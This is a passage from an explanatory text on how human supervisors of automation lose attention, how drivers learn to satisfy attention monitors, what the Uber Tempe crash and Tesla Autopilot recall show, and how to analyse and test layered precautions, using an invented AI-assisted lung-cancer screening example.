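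People probably adapt more to protection they notice. A driver barely feels a seat belt working until she brakes hard or crashes, but a car that steers itself relieves her of work the whole time it is steering.

### Attention in a partly automated car

A partly automated car keeps its lane, speed and distance, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Because she has less to do, her attention drifts, usually without consequence. The carmaker adds a monitor, such as a sensor that detects hands on the wheel or a camera that tracks her gaze. If the monitor detects no sign of attention for a set time, the car gives a reminder, then more insistent ones, and may finally slow down and lock her out of the automation. She gets the first reminder often enough to learn when it comes and what makes it stop.

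In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, describes a study that followed drivers as they got used to Volvo's Pilot Assist. After a month, drivers using the system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

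IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two further studies, done with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. In the first, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, which divided the drivers into three groups.

| Group | Improved lane-centring | Improved attention reminders | Distraction while using Pilot Assist |
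|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | No | Rose in the second half of the month |
| Second | Yes | No | Rose in the second half of the month |
| Third | Yes | Yes | High throughout, at more than 30% of the time |

All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Drivers chose when to switch the system on, so part of this difference may come from using it on easy roads or when they wanted to do something else.

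The study cannot show whether the better reminders helped. No group had them without the improved lane-centring, and the researchers recruited only frequent highway drivers for the third group. If better lane-centring made drivers more confident while better reminders made them more attentive, the two effects could have hidden each other.

In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. The participants drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. For about half of the warnings, they had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently weren't moving it enough for the sensor to register.

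Drivers responded to the first reminder within about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those led to lockouts, 12 of which involved the same driver. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. A reminder was therefore about 70% less likely to escalate by the end of the month.

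During the reminders and the ten seconds before and after them, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner once a reminder had stopped. Counting only escalations would give the false impression that the drivers had become much more attentive.

IIHS is cautious about what this means for safety. Long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, so a reminder that interrupts a long lapse may help even if the driver soon looks away again. The study also had no group without reminders, so the drivers' attention might have declined as much or more without them. With only 14 people, a few individuals could have produced much of the change.

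### Satisfying the monitor without watching the road

A driver can do what a monitor measures without being as attentive as its designer wants. The invented example below shows how much attention three monitors would guarantee if drivers did only the minimum needed to satisfy them.

| The monitor requires | Minimum that satisfies it | Time spent looking at the road |
|---|---|---|
| A nudge of the wheel every 30 seconds | Nudging without looking up | 0% |
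| No glance away longer than 4 seconds | 3.5 seconds away, then half a second back | 12.5% |
| No more than 10 seconds away in any 30 | 10 seconds away, 20 back | 67% |

The third rule is much harder to satisfy while reading a phone, because short glances at the road do not reset the count. But it would also give more needless reminders to drivers who were checking their mirrors or looking for traffic at a junction. Gaze is an imperfect measure of attention, too. The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them uncovered as much of each picture as those working alone, but missed more defects.

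Crash investigations suggest that the difference between holding the wheel and paying attention matters on real roads. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, NHTSA found that the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, long enough for a car at 65 mph to cover about 230 metres. In the eleven crashes with further data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

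Fortune (2022) reported the agency's finding that drivers in many of the crashes it reviewed had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required. The finding shows that drivers can comply with the monitor and still fail to respond to a hazard in plain view. Because it covers only crashes, it does not measure how often having hands on the wheel helped drivers avoid one.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. A trained operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The timeline below combines the sequence of events in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*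 (2019), with Volvo's later simulation of its own safety system.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Uber's system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 2.5 | Volvo's collision warning would have sounded |
| 1.4 | Volvo's emergency braking would have begun |
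| 1.2 | Uber's system identifies an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer away |
| 0 | The vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 39 mph |

Uber's system discarded an object's previous positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the pedestrian was moving across the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. One should expect such failures in an experimental system, so the test's safety depended on the other safeguards.

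Uber and Volvo had arranged for Volvo's warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulation, its braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, but a British test with a dummy and a bicycle gave similar results.

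Uber added the one-second delay as a precaution against braking hard for hazards that did not exist. When a situation called for hard braking, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert her when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Needless braking is dangerous on public roads. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle, though these figures do not show how many of those collisions followed sudden braking.

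About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made recording simpler, and using one operator per vehicle let Uber test more vehicles. But the remaining operator now also had to record these events, which sometimes meant looking away from the road.

Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. While the vehicle was moving on the night of the crash, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

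### How each choice relied on a weakened safeguard

Each decision is easier to defend if the other safeguards were working:

| Choice | Safeguard it relied on | How another choice had weakened that safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off Volvo's emergency braking | Uber's own braking | The delay and the limits on braking held it back |
| Delay hard braking | An attentive operator | She worked alone, with an extra task and no alert at the start of the delay |
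| Remove the second operator | Supervision of the first | Managers seldom looked at the video |
| Review video rarely | Reports of misconduct by colleagues | There was no longer a colleague in the vehicle |

The last row is a plausible inference. Uber encouraged operators to report one another, and nobody had ever reported this operator. A second person in the front seat would very likely have noticed a television show playing.

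The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak supervision, risk assessment and protection against complacency as contributing factors. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. So much uneventful driving gives people a reason to stop watching, though it is impossible to know whether she used her phone because she felt protected or would have done so anyway.

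Uber's limits on braking also show that a single repair might have achieved little. One limit kept braking from building up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the vehicle needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking Uber allowed, but the system identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which cuts the build-up time to 0.35 seconds.

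The next table gives rough impact speeds, calculated from the vehicle's recorded speeds. The calculation assumes that the brakes had no lag and that Uber had allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable.

| | Original build-up limit | Higher build-up limit |
|---|---|---|
| One-second delay kept | About 39 mph | About 39 mph |
| Delay removed | 30 to 35 mph | 22 to 23 mph |

Raising the limit is almost useless while the delay remains, because only 0.2 seconds are left to brake. Without the delay, raising the limit lowers the impact speed by roughly another 10 mph. A team that tested the higher limit without removing the delay might have rejected it as worthless.

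By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the delay and restored the second operator. It had also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, which suggests the original conflict was solvable. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. This system is harder to fool than one that responds to a nudge of the wheel, because a person examines the video.

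Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But it had also reduced its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, so the result does not show that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall followed a long investigation by NHTSA, which NHTSA based on 956 reported crashes, including 446 that it analysed in detail with video and vehicle data. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), 467 of the crashes were relevant and fell into three groups:

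- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

The agency concluded that Autopilot gave drivers a great deal of confidence but did too little to keep them engaged. The monitor may also have caused some of the accidental disengagements. Drivers had to apply a slight turning force to the wheel to stop a reminder, but too much force switched off the automated steering while the cruise control stayed on. Some of the 111 crashes may have begun this way.

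Tesla's remedy was mostly more monitoring and more prominent reminders. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, closer monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on, and, on two models, larger text higher on the screen. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. With an optional setting, accidentally overriding the steering would also switch off the cruise control, so the car would slow noticeably.

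The suspension could have mixed effects. A driver who has learned to nudge the wheel in time avoids most escalated warnings, so penalizing escalation gives her another reason to perfect her timing. But frequent warnings could also count towards a suspension, and those became more common as the drivers in the IIHS study gained experience. Whether the penalty encourages attention or only better timing therefore depends on how many warnings count as frequent.

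In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had already received the remedy. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved slippery roads and five followed accidental steering overrides, so all three types of crash had continued. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving.

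To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs crash rates per mile with and without the new software. Twenty crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, because one that prevented half of such crashes would still leave many. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the software, along with counts of warnings and suspensions. The warning counts will be hard to interpret alone. An increase could mean stricter monitoring or less attentive drivers, and a decrease could mean that drivers are paying more attention or have become better at timing their responses to avoid warnings.

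By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (almost 99%) had received the software remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure whether their drivers watch the road.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a different suspected weakness in Full Self-Driving, a separate Tesla system that also needs a driver's supervision. The system may fail to detect when poor visibility has impaired it and to warn the driver appropriately. In March 2026, the agency moved this investigation to a more advanced stage that often precedes a recall and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Monitoring the driver cannot replace that warning, because a driver who is watching the road closely may still not know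 that glare or fog has impaired the cameras until the car fails to brake.

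## Analysing a set of precautions before deployment

Someone who reviewed Uber's choices one at a time could easily have approved them all, because each relied on a safeguard that another had weakened. A designer can look for such links before a system goes into use, in five steps:

1. List the errors people could make and their causes.
2. Draw a matrix of precautions against causes.
3. Find what the precautions share.
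4. Estimate how often they will fail together.
5. Decide what to drop, reorder or separate.

In this invented example, a hospital uses AI software to look for lung cancer on chest scans. The first radiologist has to record her reading before the software shows her anything. The software then marks suspicious spots and shows its confidence in each one, or its confidence that the scan is clear. If it has found a spot she didn't record, she gets an alert to look again before she signs the report. A second radiologist then checks the scan, with the first report and the software's marks on the screen.

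### Step 1: List the errors and their causes

The obvious errors come from how each part can fail. The software may miss a cancer, and the reader may take the absence of a mark as reassurance (an omission error). The software may mark a harmless scar that she then reports as cancer (a commission error). She may also dismiss a correct alert because most of the earlier ones were false, or miss a broken rib because the software's marks kept her attention on the lungs.

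A list like this leaves out accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find them. The analyst first names the losses to avoid, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the work and what feedback they get. For each action in the diagram, she asks how it could be unsafe, and finally what circumstances would bring that about. STPA distinguishes four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

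| How the action is unsafe | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|
| It is missing | No alert appears for a tumour in the liver, because the software searches only the lungs |
| It does harm in this situation | An alert marks an old scar, and the reader stops searching before she reaches the cancer |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The second reader opens the scan before the first has answered an alert, and takes the draft report as final |
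| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The first reader spends ten seconds on her own reading, enough to enter "normal" and unlock the software's marks |

In the last example, the first reader has followed the rule and the software has accepted a valid entry. But the reader now relies on the alert instead of searching the scan properly, when the alert was meant to catch slips after a proper search. The second reader sees a report in which the scan is recorded as read by a colleague without help, and trusts the report more than she should.

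STPA doesn't estimate how likely each problem is, and a thorough analysis can produce a very long list of them, so the hospital still needs some way to tell which matter most.

### Step 2: Draw the matrix

The matrix has a row for each cause of error and a column for each precaution. Each cell gives the expected direction of the effect, the strength of the evidence for it, and whether the effect is likely to grow or fade over months of use. An evidence grade of A means several experiments agree. B means only one experiment is relevant, or the results are mixed or come from very different work. C means the entry rests on reasoning alone.

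| Cause of error | Confidence display | Missed-finding alert | Compulsory first reading | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed vigilance | – | Helps, A | Helps, C, fades | Helps, B |
| Complacency | Harms, C, grows | Harms, A, grows | Helps, C, fades | Harms, B, grows |
| Automation bias | Harms, B | Harms, B | Helps, B | Unclear, C |
| Miscalibrated trust | Helps, B | Harms, B, grows | Unclear, B | – |
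| Overload | Unclear, C | Harms, B | Harms, C | Harms, C |
| Diffused responsibility | – | Harms, C, grows | Helps, C | Harms, B |
| Loss of skill | – | Harms, C, grows | Helps, C, grows | – |

The grades are judgements, and another designer might reasonably change some of them. The alert gets an A for complacency because, in Skitka's flight experiment and the study of electronic prescribing, people missed more of the problems that an aid failed to flag. The first reading gets only a B for automation bias because having to judge first helped people choosing ingredients but not people assessing psychiatric patients. Most of the entries about time are guesses, since few of the experiments lasted longer than an afternoon.

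The row for complacency is the most worrying for the hospital. Three of the four precautions make complacency worse, probably more so over time, and the one that counters it may become less effective as the first reading becomes a formality. The system could therefore perform well in its first month but much worse in its second year.

Adding up the cells of the matrix would be misleading, because "harms" could mean one extra missed cancer in a thousand or fifty, and a precaution with four harmful side effects may still be the best of the set. The matrix is more useful for finding a precaution whose benefit depends on something another precaution damages. For example, the second reader is most valuable on scans where the software found nothing, but after months of accurate alerts she will have learned that those scans are usually clear.

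### Step 3: Find what the precautions share

In this hospital, one model gives every spot on the scan a score from 0 to 100. The confidence display is based on this score, and an alert appears if an unrecorded spot scores above 30. If the model gives a real cancer a score of 5, the radiologist sees "clear, 95%" and no alert. Both signs are reassuring, but they come from the same wrong score.

To find such links, the designer can list everything each precaution needs in order to work, then imagine losing each item in turn:

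| What they share | Which precautions need it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Confidence display, alert | The model has never seen a rare type of cancer |
| The image | All four | The patient moved and the scan is blurred |
| The first report | Second reader | The word "normal" discourages a full search |
| Radiologists' time | Both readings, answers to alerts | Two people are ill and the queue doubles |

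In layers of protection analysis, chemical engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by counting the safeguards against it. They count a safeguard only if it could prevent the accident by itself, can be audited, and works independently of both the accident's initial cause and every other safeguard they count. If a tank's level control and its high-level alarm use the same sensor, engineers cannot count both.

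Suppose the accident begins when the first radiologist overlooks a cancer. Her compulsory reading can't count as protection, because it is what failed. The confidence display and the alert use the same model, so at most one of them counts. The second reader doesn't count, because she works from the first report and the same marks. The four precautions therefore provide at most one independent safeguard. Even that one would fail another common requirement, that a layer stop at least nine accidents in ten.

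The independence test exposes double counting well, but it is too strict for deciding which precautions to keep. A second reader who is partly influenced by the first report may still find many cancers, which the test does not count.

The official failure rate of a safeguard may also leave out errors by the people who maintain it. *SIL 3 SIL 2 and Unicorns* (2019), a consultancy paper, criticises the standard calculations for automatic safety systems because they don't account for specific human errors. A system may have a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, but a single human error can be much more likely than that. In the hospital, a technician might switch the alert off during maintenance and forget to switch it back on.

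### Step 4: Estimate joint failure

The best-known way to quantify partial dependence comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants. An analyst estimates N, the chance that the second of two actions fails if it is unaffected by the first, then picks one of five levels of dependence based on how closely the actions are related in function, place and time. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second action fails once the first has failed.

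| Dependence | Formula | If N = 0.01 | Both fail (N = 0.01 for each) | If N = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 20% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 | 24% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15% | 1 in 660 | 31% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 51% | 1 in 200 | 60% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 | 100% |

In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) point out that all five equations are versions of one formula, a + (1 − a)N, where a is the degree of dependence and equals 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. In effect, once the first action has failed, the second repeats that failure in a fraction a of cases and has its normal chance of failing, N, in the rest.

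The formula implies that making a check more reliable achieves little if it depends on another. Suppose two checks have moderate dependence, and a hospital improves the second so that it fails once in 1,000 cases instead of once in 100. The two checks would then fail together about once in 700 cases instead of once in 660. Lowering the dependence from moderate to low would reduce joint failures far more.

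Suppose each radiologist in the example misses 20% of cancers when reading alone, the software misses 10%, and readers dismiss 20% of correct alerts. By the product rule, the first reader would miss 200 of 1,000 cancers, 56 of those would still be missed after the alert, and the second reader would miss 11 of those 56.

The hospital can replace part of this calculation with data by running the software on old scans that radiologists misread. These are likely to be difficult scans, so suppose the software finds only 150 of the 200 cancers. If readers dismiss 30 of the 150 correct alerts, 80 cancers reach the second reader unreported:

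- On 50 scans, the software found nothing. The second reader sees a clean image, a report that says "normal" and a high confidence figure. High dependence seems a fair guess, so she misses 60%, or 30 cancers.
- On the other 30, she can see that the software marked a spot and her colleague rejected it. The disagreement invites her to look, so dependence may be low. She misses 24%, or about seven.

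The estimate is now 37 missed cancers, more than three times the product rule's prediction. The estimate would be 19 if dependence were low for all 80 scans, and 48 if it were high for all of them. Most of the missed cancers are on scans where the software was silent, so the hospital should look for improvements there.

### How little data supports the levels

Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for the values 5%, 14.3% and 50%, and advised later researchers to revise them when data became available. According to Yang and Park, analysts have instead used the formulas unchanged for more than 40 years.

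Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate *a* from experiments. They used errors that student operators made while raising the power of a simulated nuclear reactor, and counted how often the students failed at both actions in a pair. The estimates for the eight pairs they published as examples range from 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials.

One student's result can change these figures a lot. For the lowest estimate, five of 15 students failed at the first action of the pair, and one of those five also failed at the second, so a is 20%. If one more of the five had failed at the second action, a would have been 40%, and if none had, it would have been zero.

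The estimates are probably also too high. To calculate a, Yang and Park needed to know how often the second action fails independently of the first, and they used a standard value of 1 in 1,000. But the students failed at the first actions in 6% to 33% of trials. If they would have failed at the second action 20% of the time anyway, the result of one in five would be consistent with independence, and the estimate for this pair would fall from 20% to zero. All eight examples also include at least one joint failure, so they can't represent pairs that never failed together.

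A further problem for the hospital is that THERP's levels were meant for actions that influence one another. In an earlier example, two radiologists who never communicated each missed 10% of tumours, and both missed the same 3.25%. This gives *a* = 25%, which is between moderate and high dependence. An analyst who considered only how closely the two readings were related in place and time might have chosen zero dependence.

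One error can also make the next less likely. For example, a radiologist who has just learned of a mistake may read the next scan with extra care. According to the abstract of *Human Failure Event Dependence*, the THERP equations range only from zero to complete positive dependence, so they cover only cases where one error has no effect on the next or makes it more likely.

Other researchers have tried to replace the fixed levels with an account of causes. In *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh argue that predefined levels often lack an explicit causal explanation, and propose a network that links errors to conditions such as stress and workload. Under newer guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analyst considers what relationship could connect two failures. If they are neither independent nor completely dependent, the analyst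 estimates the probability of the second failure under the conditions the first created. This is closer to the hospital's problem, where the first reader's mistake changes what the second reader sees.

Analysts also set a minimum value for the probability that several human errors happen together, so that multiplication does not produce absurdly small numbers. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) suggest that this minimum may originally have been meant to make analysts check very low results for overlooked dependence. Many analysts have instead treated it as an absolute limit. A hospital that calculates a joint failure rate of one in a million should likewise go back to Step 3 before accepting the figure.

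A hospital can measure its own level of dependence, which is better than borrowing one from nuclear power. Suppose second readers are given 100 old scans on which the first reader missed a cancer, without the report or the software's marks, and they miss the cancer on 45. They normally miss 20% of cancers, so a is (0.45 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 31%. Sampling error leaves a range of roughly 19% to 44%, which is wide but much narrower than the range from low to high dependence. If the hospital sees 100 cancers a year and first readers miss 20, collecting the scans would take five years, so it would probably have to pool its archive with those of other hospitals.

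### Do bad conditions multiply?

The calculation in Step 4 used a fixed 20% miss rate for each radiologist, but this rate depends on working conditions. A common way to adjust for them is SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory produced for the NRC. SPAR-H starts with a basic error rate for the type of task and multiplies it by a number for each of eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, experience and training, complexity, ergonomics, procedures, fitness for duty, and work processes.

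Precautions often work by improving one of these factors, so the rule for combining the factors affects how useful a precaution seems. Suppose the basic error rate is 1%, time pressure alone raises it to 5% and a badly designed screen alone raises it to 4%. Together they raise it to 20% if the factors multiply, or 8% if the increases add. Redesigning the screen brings the rate for people under time pressure down to 5% in both cases, which is a reduction of 15 percentage points if the factors multiply and 3 if the increases add.

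Little evidence supports the choice of multiplication. In *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) reviewed several methods for the NRC and interviewed eight specialists, mostly developers of such methods. The specialists generally explained multiplication as a historical convention. Nearly all believed that the factors influence one another, but most of the methods treat them as independent because nobody knew how to model the connections.

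Few studies have directly tested how the effects of several factors combine. *Combined Effect of Multiple Performance Shaping Factors on Human Reliability* (Liu and Liu, 2020), one of two reviews that Baweja and colleagues discuss, concludes that the papers on this question seem to favour adding the separate effects. In experiments on combinations such as heat and noise, the joint effect was very rarely larger than the sum of the separate effects. But most of these studies covered only one or two factors, and a finding about heat and noise may not apply to alerts and time pressure.

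Multiplication can also produce probabilities above 1, which are impossible. If a third factor multiplied the 20% error rate in the example by ten, the result would be 200%. SPAR-H includes a correction for such cases. The NRC's newer method adds the effects of most factors instead. In a simulation, Baweja and colleagues found that it still gave probabilities above 1 in about 1% to nearly 50% of scenarios, depending on the type of failure.

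The multipliers are also uncertain. According to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, the developers took error rates from THERP and other sources where they could, and used expert judgement to extrapolate the rest. One factor can also act partly through another. *Performance shaping factor dependency assessment*, a study of aviation accident reports, found 16 such combinations, eight of which were judged large enough to include in an analysis. In the hospital, a confusing screen may cause errors partly by using up the reader's time. An analyst who counts both the screen and the time pressure in full will count some errors twice.

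A sensible designer will calculate the benefit of a precaution under both rules. If the screen redesign is worth its cost even when it removes only 3 percentage points, the hospital can go ahead without determining which rule applies. If the redesign is worth its cost only when it removes 15, the hospital needs its own measurements first.

### Step 5: Drop, reorder or separate

The hospital can drop the confidence figure on scans that the software considers clear. The figure gives the radiologist nothing to check, and it repeats information she already has from the absence of an alert. The figures beside marked spots can stay, because she can compare each one with the spot itself.

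Next, it can have the second radiologist record her own findings before she sees the first report or any of the software's marks. If this reduces her dependence to moderate on all 80 scans, she misses 31% of the cancers, or 25.

It could also add alerts from a second model with different training data, so that the alerts don't depend only on the model that produces the marks. Suppose the second model finds 15 of the 50 cancers that the first model missed, and the first reader again accepts 80% of these alerts. She then reports 12 more cancers. The table combines the two changes and gives the number of cancers that everyone misses.

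| Missed cancers per 1,000 | One model | Second model added |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader sees the report and marks first | 37 | 29 |
| Second reader records her own findings first | 25 | 21 |

The second model prevents about eight missed cancers if the hospital leaves the second reading as it is, but only about four if the hospital also reorders that reading. The model will add false alarms in either case. Reordering costs much less than adding the model, so the hospital should reorder first and then decide whether preventing about four more missed cancers justifies the extra false alarms.

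All of this depends on the guess that hiding the report and marks will lower dependence. If both radiologists miss a cancer mainly because it is faint, hiding this information won't help. Dependence would stay high on the 50 silent scans and moderate on the other 30, and the second reader would miss 39 cancers. That is slightly more than before, because she would no longer see the spots her colleague had dismissed. The software should therefore show her those spots once she has recorded her own findings. The trial with 100 old scans would give the hospital some idea of whether the guess is right before it changes anyone's work.

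It is harder to get radiologists to do the first reading carefully. A minimum reading time would probably achieve little, since a busy radiologist can just wait until it has passed, much as drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel. The hospital could instead compare each radiologist's first findings with the final diagnosis and tell her which cancers she missed. In Cymek's monitoring experiments, similar feedback seems to have kept people from leaving the work to a partner.

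### Rasmussen's objection

An analysis before deployment describes the precautions as people intend to carry them out. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) that practice moves away from such intentions because people at every level of an organisation are under pressure to save money and effort. Where there are several layers of defence, weakening one usually has no visible effect, because the others still prevent the accident. The layers therefore tend to weaken together. Whether a shortcut is dangerous then depends on shortcuts that other people have taken elsewhere, which the person taking it cannot see.

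The hospital's figures show how this could happen. Suppose it sees 100 cancers a year and has reordered the second reading. First readers miss 20 cancers, the alert and the second reader catch 17 or 18 of these, and two or three go unnoticed. Over the next two years, first readers become hasty and start to miss 30 a year. If the later checks work as well as before, the number that go unnoticed rises from 2.5 a year to 3.8, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The real rise might be even smaller, because the cancers people miss through haste are often easy ones that a later check will catch.

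The alert and the second reader now catch about 26 cancers a year that the first reader missed. This is a sign that the first reading has got worse, but managers might well take it as proof that these precautions are working better.

Then the hospital runs short of radiologists and considers ending the second reading. According to the original analysis, this would raise the number of missed cancers from 2.5 a year to 8. The actual number would be 12, because the first readings have deteriorated since the analysis was done. The manager who makes the decision has read the analysis correctly but still underestimates how many cancers would be missed.

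The objection is strong against any analysis that a hospital does once and files away. Layers are still useful, since even with hasty first readings the layered system misses far fewer cancers than a single reader would. Rasmussen's own remedy was to identify the limits of safe operation and make them visible to the people working near those limits. The hospital could do this by measuring each layer separately: how many cancers the first reader records unaided, how many correct alerts she dismisses, and how many cancers the second reader finds on scans where the software gave no alert. It should set a limit for each measure in advance, and repeat the analysis when a limit is crossed, when the supplier updates the model, or when someone proposes removing a layer because the others seem to be working.

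## Testing precautions together

An analysis before deployment depends on guesses about how people will respond to each precaution. Trials can replace those guesses with measurements, but testing the precautions one at a time is not enough to measure how they interact. If one trial compares people with and without precaution A, and another does the same for B, neither measures the error rate with both precautions in place. In the earlier example, these trials could not have shown whether adding B to A lowered the error rate to 4% or raised it to 11%.

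Guastaferro, Moucheraud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrating implementation science and intervention optimization* that a trial comparing a whole package with nothing cannot measure what each part contributes, or whether the parts strengthen or weaken one another.

A factorial trial fills both gaps by randomly assigning people to every combination of the precautions, as Skitka did in her second flight experiment and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with the apartment formula and the notice. It can also detect effects that occur only when precautions are combined. *E‐cigarette support for smoking cessation* (Kimber et al., 2023) reports a trial of several kinds of online support for smokers who were using e-cigarettes to quit. No component had a significant effect on its own, but tailored advice on flavours combined with text messages increased the odds of abstinence (odds ratio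 1.55, confidence interval 1.13 to 2.14). Someone who had tested the two separately could easily have dropped both. The researchers warn that they had not predicted this interaction and that others need to replicate it.

### Three precautions in eight groups

The hospital that uses AI to look for lung cancer could test its confidence display, alert and compulsory first reading in a 2×2×2 trial, in which each of eight groups gets a different combination of the three precautions, from none to all. Suppose it recruits 200 radiologists, puts 25 in each group and gives them all the same difficult scans. The results here are invented.

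| Group | Display | Alert | First reading | Cancers missed | Extra seconds per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | – | – | 42% | 5 |
| 3 | – | Yes | – | 38% | 10 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | – | 40% | 15 |
| 5 | – | – | Yes | 42% | 40 |
| 6 | Yes | – | Yes | 34% | 45 |
| 7 | – | Yes | Yes | 30% | 50 |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 32% | 55 |

The main effect of a precaution is its average effect across all combinations of the others. For the first reading, the hospital compares groups 5 to 8, which miss 34.5% of cancers on average, with groups 1 to 4, which miss 42.5%. For the alert, it compares groups 3, 4, 7 and 8 with the rest. Each comparison uses all 200 people, with 100 on each side. CADIO, a research centre that promotes this approach to building behavioural treatments, calls this a kind of recycling in its *Informal introduction to factorial experimental designs*.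 Three separate trials with the same precision would need 600 people. In one project that CADIO describes, researchers needed about 500 people to test six parts of a programme for quitting smoking, instead of more than 3,000.

Main effects can mislead when precautions interact. The display reduces misses by three points on average, but it reduces them by eight without an alert and increases them by two with one. Perhaps readers dismiss an alert when the figure beside it is only 35%. If the hospital had tested each precaution in a separate trial, it would have adopted all three, as in group 8, although group 7 misses fewer cancers and takes five seconds less per scan.

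### What it costs to measure an interaction

Detecting an interaction usually takes far more people than detecting a main effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). If N people are divided equally among the four combinations of two precautions, with a standard deviation σ within each group, a main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 people each. Its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)), or 2σ/√N. The interaction is the difference between two differences, which involves four averages of N/4 people each, so its standard error is √(4σ²/(N/4)), or 4σ/√N, which is twice as large.

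To halve a standard error, researchers need four times as many people. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs four times the sample, and one half as large needs 16 times. If radiologists' miss rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, these numbers give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result:

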